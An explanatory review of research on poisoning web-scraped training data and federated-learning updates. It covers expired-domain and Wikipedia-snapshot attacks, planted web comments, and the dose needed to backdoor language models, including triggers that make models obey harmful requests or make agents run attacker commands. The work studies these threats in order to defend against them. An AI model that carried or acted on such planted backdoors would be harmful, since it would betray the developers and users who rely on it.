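# Why it is hard to vet web-scraped training data and federated-learning client updates for poisoning

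## What does it mean to vet training data and client updates for poisoning?

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. Developers are especially exposed when they use web-scraped data or federated learning. They train large language models mostly on text scraped from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. In federated learning, phones, hospitals or banks train a shared model on their own private data and send back only the resulting changes to the model.

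Vetting means deciding, before or during training, whether a document, an example or a model update is safe to learn from. This is hard for web-scraped data because the people collecting it have the full text of each page but know little about who wrote it or why. It is also hard in federated learning, where the operator works with enrolled participants but never sees their data, and often cannot see the update any one of them sent.

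### What attackers want

Poisoning is older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms. NIST sorts later attacks by their aim.

Untargeted poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. In an early example, researchers padded spam messages with many words that are common in legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these messages learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate mail too.

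Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its other answers unchanged. NIST lists an incident in which someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that the service would misclassify that family.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, often those containing a trigger, while the model otherwise acts normally. The first backdoor attack, in 2017, worked on image classifiers. Researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class they had chosen. The classifier learned to put any image with the patch into that class. Backdoors also work on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted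 documents were enough to make models write gibberish after a particular string appeared in the prompt, and ordinary text otherwise.

Poisoned material can look normal. *SAGE* (2026) assumes an attacker who alters a small number of training images so slightly that they don't look odd to a human inspector, and leaves their labels unchanged.

### From web page to training set

Developers build many training corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, all captured within two weeks in a single crawl, and a training corpus may draw on a hundred such crawls.

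Raw crawls make poor training material, so developers run them through a curation pipeline. They extract the readable text from each page's code, identify its language, filter for quality and remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, gives unusually full counts for each step:

| Step | What the developers removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction from 104 crawls | Page code | 252.6 billion |
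| Filtering by rules and by language | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-copies, such as one article under two different headers | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more inside documents | 9.7 billion |
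| Sampling by topic and quality | Whatever the final mix did not need | 3.15 billion |

In the last step, automatic classifiers sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and the developers drew more heavily on some of the resulting 480 groups than on others. Web pages made up 76.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first and largest stage of training.

The order of the steps varies between developers. The pipeline for *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, identifies the language and filters web addresses early, then cleans lines, filters whole documents, removes personal information and runs global deduplication last. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed exact copies near the start, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion before any quality rule ran. All three teams built their pipelines to find readable text with little repetition,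 and none of the steps they list tests for poisoning.

### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google as a way to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. A central server coordinates the training, and each participating device or institution is a client. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

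1. The server selects some clients that meet its conditions. A phone may have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data. The change this makes to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, is the client's update.
4. The server combines the updates. The formula for doing so is the aggregation rule.
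5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the parameters of the shared model after round $t$, $K$ is the number of clients, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the parameters client $k$ gets by training the current model $w_t$ on its own data. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, and $n$ is the total over all clients, so a client with a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the weight. Usually only a fraction $C$ of the clients takes part in a round, and the sum and $n$ then cover only those clients. Each client passes over its data $E$ times, in batches of $B$ examples.

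The same rule can be written in terms of updates. If client $k$'s update is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$, then the new model is the old one plus the weighted average of the $\Delta_k$. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) uses this form, with an extra factor that lets the server scale the step.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 1.0, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. After training, they return 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. The new value is the average weighted by number of examples, 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.05. If the smallest client returns 11 instead of 1.2, the result rises to 2.03, because a plain weighted average doesn't limit how far one client can move the model.

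An attacker who controls a client can poison training in two ways. In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker adds bad examples to the client's local data and lets the client train as instructed. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update instead of training honestly on the local data.

Honest updates also differ from one another because client data are heterogeneous, meaning that their distribution varies from client to client. The literature also calls such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). McMahan and colleagues define the condition in terms of the model's error. Let $f(w)$ be the average error of a model $w$ over all clients' data, and $F_k(w)$ its average error over client $k$'s data. If examples were assigned to clients at random, $F_k(w)$ would equal $f(w)$ on average. With heterogeneous data, $F_k(w)$ can be an arbitrarily bad approximation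 of $f(w)$.

Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, compiled results on a standard collection of some 800,000 handwritten letters and digits, and on a version of it in which each client holds one writer's characters. Median accuracy was 88.84% on the original and 80.94% on the version split by writer. The studies used different models, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide, but one would expect slower and less accurate learning when clients pull the model in different directions.

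Practitioners loosely divide federated systems into cross-device and cross-silo, as *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) explains. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are a very large number of consumer devices, each tied to a person. Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known example. In cross-silo learning, the clients are a few institutions, such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues put a typical cross-silo system at 2 to 100 clients. A cross-device system has a million to ten billion devices. Its training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, and the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round.

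### The decision and its two errors

Vetting means deciding whether to accept or reject each item. Rejecting a clean item is a false positive, and accepting a poisoned one is a false negative. A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags, and its true positive rate is the share of poisoned items it catches. Most detectors give each item a score, and someone has to choose the score at which rejection starts. A stricter threshold catches more poisoned items but also rejects more clean ones.

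Even a low error rate affects many documents in a web corpus. A vetting method with a 1% false positive rate would discard about 97 million clean documents if applied to the 9.7 billion that remained after deduplication for Olmo 3.

Ordinary quality filters suggest how much good data such mistakes can discard. One common rule, meant to remove garbled text, drops pages with too few alphabetic characters, and Li and colleagues found that it also drops good mathematics pages full of formulas. With the usual thresholds, the rules they examined kept 32.6% of 39.1 billion documents. After they deleted five rules, loosened three and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from this stage, 87.3% survived. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the additional material was junk, and they ran a second filter to catch it. But a defender who rejects freely can still lose a lot of useful text.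 *SAGE* therefore reports how much data a defence discards as well as whether the attack still succeeds, and its standard is that a model trained on the cleaned data should be about as accurate as one trained on unpoisoned data.

Developers could test the finished model instead of vetting its inputs. The usual test measures accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. This often works against untargeted poisoning, and NIST expects the damage to show up in standard performance measures, although by then the developer has already paid for the training. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, think untargeted poisoning can stay undetected for a long time in federated systems. Both views can be right if NIST means a large drop in accuracy and a patient attacker causes only a small one.

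Accuracy tests are much worse at detecting attacks with the other aims. A targeted attack that spoils one answer lowers the score on a 10,000-example test set by 0.01 percentage points, and only if the test set includes the target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls targeted attacks insidious for this reason. A backdoor may not change the score at all, because clean test data do not contain the trigger.

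Souly and colleagues could measure their backdoors because they had planted them and knew the trigger. They had their models continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, which measures how improbable a text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is enough to indicate visibly degraded text. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but a similar-looking string did not. A tester who guesses at triggers can therefore come close and still see nothing unusual.

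### What the checker can see

Someone checking web-scraped data has the full text of each page, its address and the date of the crawl, and can run any program over them, but does not know who wrote the page or why. A false statement about a medicine may come from an attacker, a careless writer or someone who believes it, and the words can be identical in all three cases. The history of an address helps with some pages, but about a third of the pages in the August 2026 crawl came from addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before.

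In federated learning the server never receives the raw data, and how much information it has about a contributor depends on the setting. A cross-silo server can address each institution by name and track it from round to round, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such clients are usually bound by contract. A cross-device server has little information about a phone beyond the fact that it met the conditions for taking part. According to Avent and colleagues, such systems do not use client identifiers, and a given phone will probably help train a model only once, so the server cannot build a record of its behaviour.

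That leaves only the update to vet. Where the server can see an individual update, it is a long list of numbers that nobody can read the way they read a web page. For a small network that McMahan and colleagues used to recognise handwritten digits, the list has more than 1.6 million numbers. The server also can't tell from an odd update what caused it. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, for detection, deliberate untargeted poisoning is no different from a system failure that accidentally corrupts the numbers.

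Updates can nevertheless reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues show that, for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries in an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. This is one reason to use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of client updates but no single update. McMahan and colleagues also wanted servers to keep updates only briefly, and noted that clients could send them through an anonymising network such as Tor, because the server can average updates without knowing who sent them. These measures protect the people whose data the clients hold, but they also remove most of the information a checker could use to detect poisoning.

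## How can an outsider's content enter a web-scale training set?

Someone who vets a web dataset can inspect every page or image in it, but only as it was that day. Afterwards, owners edit their pages, domain names change hands, and strangers leave comments. A developer who downloads from the same URLs a year later gets some different material that nobody has checked.

Most early researchers on poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and measured the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how an outsider could get content into a real dataset in the first place. They found cheap ways to do this for ten published image datasets and for any dataset built from Wikipedia, without breaking into a computer.

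### Links whose contents change

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion image addresses with captions. The images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies of them raises privacy and copyright problems, so each user runs a program that fetches them from the original sites. By then, the content at those addresses may have changed since the publisher compiled the list. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning.

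Domain names make the attack easy. A site's owner only rents its name, and when the owner stops paying, anyone can register it and serve any image from the old addresses. The captions stay as they were, because they are part of the published list. Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten datasets in 2022 and counted the images on domains that had expired, then worked out how many of those images $1,000 would buy. Six of the ten show the range:

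| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

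Older lists tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) would have cost $60 a year.

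An attacker may need to control only a tiny fraction of the dataset. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images for each target in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-and-text model on it. The model then gave the wrong label they had chosen to 60% of their ten target images. In a parallel test, they made a filter for sexual content flag about 90% of the harmless images they had picked.

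The attack affects only people who download a dataset after an attacker has bought domains it links to. To check whether people were still downloading, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged every request and replied with an error message. Excluding search engines and other crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. For CC-3M they still had the original images, and among domains hosting more than ten of them they found only one such case, a domain name reseller whose server returned an advertisement for every image. For LAION-400M they had kept only numerical summaries of the images, and ordinary changes made the search harder. By August 2022, nine months after the release, about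 183 million of the 408 million images no longer matched closely, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. They sampled a few thousand domains and saw nothing malicious. This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked CC-3M through a sizeable domain, but much weaker evidence about LAION-400M, because nearly half of its images had changed.

### Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit

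Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live pages in bulk. It instead publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers train on. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But a snapshot records each article at a single moment, and any edit live at that moment stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call it frontrunning when an attacker times an edit for that moment.

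At the time of the study, snapshots of English Wikipedia began on published dates and copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when a given article would be copied. A malicious edit fails if it comes after the article is copied, or so early that a volunteer reverts it first. In 18 months of edit records, the researchers found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Accounting for both risks, they estimated that an attacker with one try per article could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

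They made no edits themselves, and they concede that limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. But an attacker targeting only a handful of articles would need a far smaller share, and could try the same article repeatedly. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier to poison because the snapshot takes less time and its timing varies less. Across 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

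### Hashes, delays and who uses them

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against each attack. For lists of links, the publisher computes a cryptographic hash of every image, a short string that changes if the image file changes at all. If $H$ is the hash function and $x_i$ is the image the publisher saw at address $i$, the list includes $h_i = H(x_i)$. A user who later downloads $x_i'$ keeps it only if $H(x_i') = h_i$. They recommend SHA-256 hashes, and nobody can feasibly make a different image with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker who buys the domain can't get a replacement image past this check.

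Websites often resize, crop and recompress their images, and these innocent changes also alter the hash. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC-3M again and compared the result with a copy from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Requiring identical hashes would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, a false positive rate of 62% if none of the changes was malicious. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep many more images, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's.

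A matching hash also shows only that an image has not changed since the publisher computed the hash, so an image that was already harmful will still pass the check. LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, computed hashes for the LAION-5B images in early 2023 in response to Carlini and colleagues' work (LAION, 2024). That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 links in the dataset to suspected child sexual abuse images. These links had been in the original list because LAION's content filters missed them. LAION then compared its hashes with about 16 million others, mostly from two child protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. But this method works only for images that someone has already identified, so it would not catch newly made poison.

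Publishers have adopted hashes unevenly. Six of the ten datasets added them after Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers, and two old collections of faces already had them. The maintainers of LAION-400M made theirs optional because many users would rather have the extra images. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a list of 12.8 billion images called CommonPool, includes a SHA-256 hash for each image and describes it as a safeguard against poisoning. The hash matters because every user has to scrape the web again to obtain the images, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Three other large datasets released after Carlini and colleagues' paper first appeared had no hashes.

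A published hash protects only the people who check it. For each of the two face datasets, Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts and found one that could verify the hashes. They later added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, the option is off by default and rejects some images that are still good. Peer reviewers objected that the attack worked only where standard integrity protections were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those protections. The record since then mostly supports them, because users still have to turn the protection on and lose some data when they do.

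Two proposed defenses against frontrunning are to copy articles in random order and to hold each snapshot back for review. Vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to catch, so spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Holding the snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much in the snapshot. Neither defense helps much on pages that few people watch or against edits too subtle for volunteers to notice.

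Wikimedia, Wikipedia's publisher, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out but does not seem to have adopted either remedy. Its engineers built a new export system in 2025. According to Wikimedia's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, the public record of that work, the system keeps the old timetable, with a full run on the first of the month. Wikimedia (2026) then dropped the mid-month run. Neither record includes random ordering or a waiting period for review. The new system exports from a stored table of page contents, so Carlini and colleagues' timings may not apply to it. But Wikimedia has no plan to retire the older job that exports current articles, and the start dates for both the old job and the new system are public.

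Neither defence is available for a general crawl. Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version of the web to compare a page with, no volunteers who revert bad changes, and no way to know how much a page should change between visits. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could trust only material that appears on many separate sites, so an attacker would have to pay for more sites, but they leave the details to others.

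### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia and lapsed domains are small targets compared with the rest of the web. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, while pages from Common Crawl make up 97% of the available pool. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines text that outsiders can add to ordinary websites they don't own, particularly public comments.

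A comment on a web page is still a long way from a training set. The page has to accept it, text extraction has to keep it, and the page has to get through the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated a probability for each step, given that the comment had passed the one before, and multiplied them:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{accepts comments}) \times P(\text{extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$$

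$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

For the first number, they searched for comment software on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found it on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they then replaced the real comments with their own text and ran the text extractor that the makers of Dolma 3 use, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied the Dolma 3 filters. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, leaving 5.5% of the pages. Deduplication made no difference.

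The result is about 0.13% of the corpus (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%), twice Wikipedia's share. It is also about thirty times the share an attacker could poison by getting bad edits into 6.5% of Wikipedia, although both figures are for an attacker who tries every page.

The filters did little to single out the planted text. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The pass rate also did not rise significantly when they had a language model revise the planted comments based on earlier results. The filters score a page as a whole and the planted text averaged 37.5 words, so whether a comment gets through probably depends mostly on the rest of the page.

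Souly and colleagues' backdoor took 250 poisoned documents. To get $n$ documents into the corpus at an inclusion probability $p$, an attacker has to try $n/p$ pages, so 250 documents at a probability of 0.0013 would take about 190,000 pages. This assumes the pages are drawn at random from a crawl, and only about 6,300 of them would accept comments. An attacker who skipped the rest would have to place about 6,300 comments, which is within the reach of ordinary comment spam.

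Some of the assumptions behind this estimate favour the attacker. Graf and colleagues count a page as open if its code contains comment software, but many such pages require an account. In a larger count from the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) took posts without an account. If those pages pass the later steps at the same rate as the others, an attacker without accounts would need to try about 820,000 pages. Server-side spam filters and moderators who delete comments would raise that number further, and neither is visible in a stored copy of a page. The calculation also starts from pages Common Crawl has already captured, and the next crawl may not include a page with a new comment.

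For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues did not post to real websites. They used only their own test sites to confirm that comments appear in the extracted text. They also used a single set of filters, and the leading AI companies may crawl and filter differently from Common Crawl and Dolma 3. The 0.13% rate could therefore be much too high or too low for any particular model. Only a very large overestimate would rule out this route, because even at a tenth of that rate an attacker would need only about 63,000 comments.

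The same method can also show that a route doesn't work, as with paid advertisements. Anyone can pay to have an advertisement appear on thousands of sites, but the advertisement usually isn't part of the page itself. The page's code reserves an empty space, which the visitor's browser fills after an automatic auction. Common Crawl saves the code without running it, so the space stays empty. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising spaces on 330,567 crawled pages.

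Crawlers that do run the code don't pick up advertisers' text either. When Graf and colleagues loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, 76% of the ad spaces held content in a sealed frame from another site, which the text extractor can't read. Another 5.6% held readable text, but it was all automatic topic suggestions from Google and stray bits of code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study excluded sponsored articles because a site's owner approves them.

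Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which could also remove planted comments. Graf and colleagues tested such rewriting on several kinds of poison. Random characters of the kind used to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger string survived in 6.7%. Plain claims that one company's product is better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore disable most backdoors that depend on an odd string but leave most ordinary-sounding falsehoods in place.

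### What the planted text does to a model

Because plain claims survive best, Graf and colleagues used them to test how poisoning affects models. They trained language models of five sizes from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then gave each model new pairs of sentences that differed only in which rival they favoured, and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's preferred rival. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

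They tested each model twice, as a base model straight after this training and again after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations so that a model answers requests helpfully and safely. The tuning data contained no poison. The scores are averages over three pairs of rivals:

| Parameters | Base, clean | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.1% poison | Tuned, clean | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.1% poison |
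|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 57.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 63.2% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 55.0% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The base models were clearly biased. At the highest dose, all five shifted by about 20 points. At the lowest dose, the shift grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest, perhaps because the larger models also trained on more text, which contained more poison in total.

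Instruction tuning removed much of this shift, and more of it in the larger models. At the highest dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The remaining shift in those two was at most 3.3 points at any dose, which is hard to tell from noise with only 20 test comparisons for each pair of rivals. The poison without conversational labels, which would be the hardest version to filter, biased the largest base model almost as strongly as the other versions but had no measurable effect on it after tuning.

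This is mildly reassuring for people who use finished chatbots, but less so for those who build on base models. The largest model tested had 1.3 billion parameters, and the experiment does not show whether the trend continues in models hundreds of times bigger. The experiment also tested a slight preference between brands, and a backdoor might respond differently to tuning because ordinary example conversations never contain its trigger.

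The doses in this experiment were also much larger than 250 documents. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, or roughly 52 billion tokens for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length they planted. They did not train a model on 250 ordinary pages with one poisoned comment each, so it remains an assumption that such pages would poison a model as effectively as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

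## How much poison is enough, and could inspection find it?

The estimate that an attacker would need several thousand comments is based on one figure, the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. Earlier researchers had usually measured poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. If the share matters, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker has to plant more documents. A larger corpus gives no such protection if only the number of documents matters, and it gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250.

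### The experiment behind the number

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each set and ran every combination three times.

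In a study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This difference in share doesn't seem to have mattered, because the charts Anthropic published don't show a much weaker attack in the largest model. With 250 documents, the smallest model ended up with the weakest backdoor. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models both began writing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, although the larger model had been trained on nearly twice as much clean text by then.

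To test the backdoor that switches from English to German, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text lay between them.

They saw nearly the same thing in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results:

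$$A = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of triggered requests that the model obeys, $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples, and $n$ is the size of the whole fine-tuning set. Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\ln(0.86/A)\,/\,\ln n\right)}{\ln 0.86}$$

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, so the attacker needs about four more examples when the set is 100 times larger. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same range about as well, so the exact numbers are unreliable outside it.

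Backdoors can fade with further training. When the researchers kept training the Pythia model on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at the start. They also fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples taught the opposite of what the poison had taught, and a developer can't choose such examples without knowing what the backdoor does. Ordinary instruction tuning may still help by accident, as it did with the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

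The 250-document figure has not been shown to hold for today's largest models. The first training stage of Olmo 3 alone used 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the largest run in this experiment. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection, noting that the backdoor produced gibberish, which is far from getting a frontier model to leak private data.

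### Harder targets and other kinds of damage

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder target, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Poisoning the training data with 250 documents had no effect at any model size. With 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of the test prompts.

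The attack worked at a much larger dose of 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents. The success rate by the same measure was 93% for one type of trigger and 11% for another. In the smallest model the rates were 13% and 2%, so larger models were more vulnerable to the same share of poison. These backdoors also survived all the clean training that turned the models into agents, which makes the fading in Souly and colleagues' German experiment less reassuring.

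The low-dose results come from single training runs and are erratic. For one of the triggers, 50,000 poisoned documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three models, from smallest to largest. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains this pattern. The only safe conclusion is that an attacker needs far more than 250 documents for this kind of behaviour, at least in models this small.

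In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) got clearer results for a similar target in fine-tuning. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near the boundary, where four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

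Although the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked, their share of the training data affected how often the model misbehaved without the trigger, which could expose the backdoor. Among successful runs with no more poisoned than clean examples, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. However, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their results are weaker evidence about very large datasets than those of Souly and colleagues, who covered a hundredfold range.

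For untargeted poisoning the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the training tokens, the relative loss of quality was roughly

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

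where $P$ is perplexity and $C$ and $a$ are fitted numbers. For a fixed amount of poison, doubling the size of the corpus halves $\varepsilon$ and divides the damage by $2^a$.

The measured values of $a$ were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time. A simple argument suggests that $a$ should be 2. A little poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The error curve is flat around the best setting for clean data, like the bottom of a bowl, so this small move raises the error in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that the argument fails because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. They also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, so the curve may not extend down to 0.00016%.

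The percentage of poisoned data also determined the outcome when Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used fine-tuning data to shift a model's opinions. One plausible reason the percentage matters less for backdoors is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more does little to teach the model a different response to it. Much of the clean data does bear on general language ability and opinions, so it counteracts the poison.

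Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to speak only German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no words, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

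They explain this with a regression model. In the first dataset, every example contains both the number task and the name, so training cannot separate the two and mostly ties German to the task. The added lists contain the task without the name and are not paired with German, so training ties German to the name instead. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, where adding clean examples raised the rate of triggered errors from 9.8% to 60.5%.

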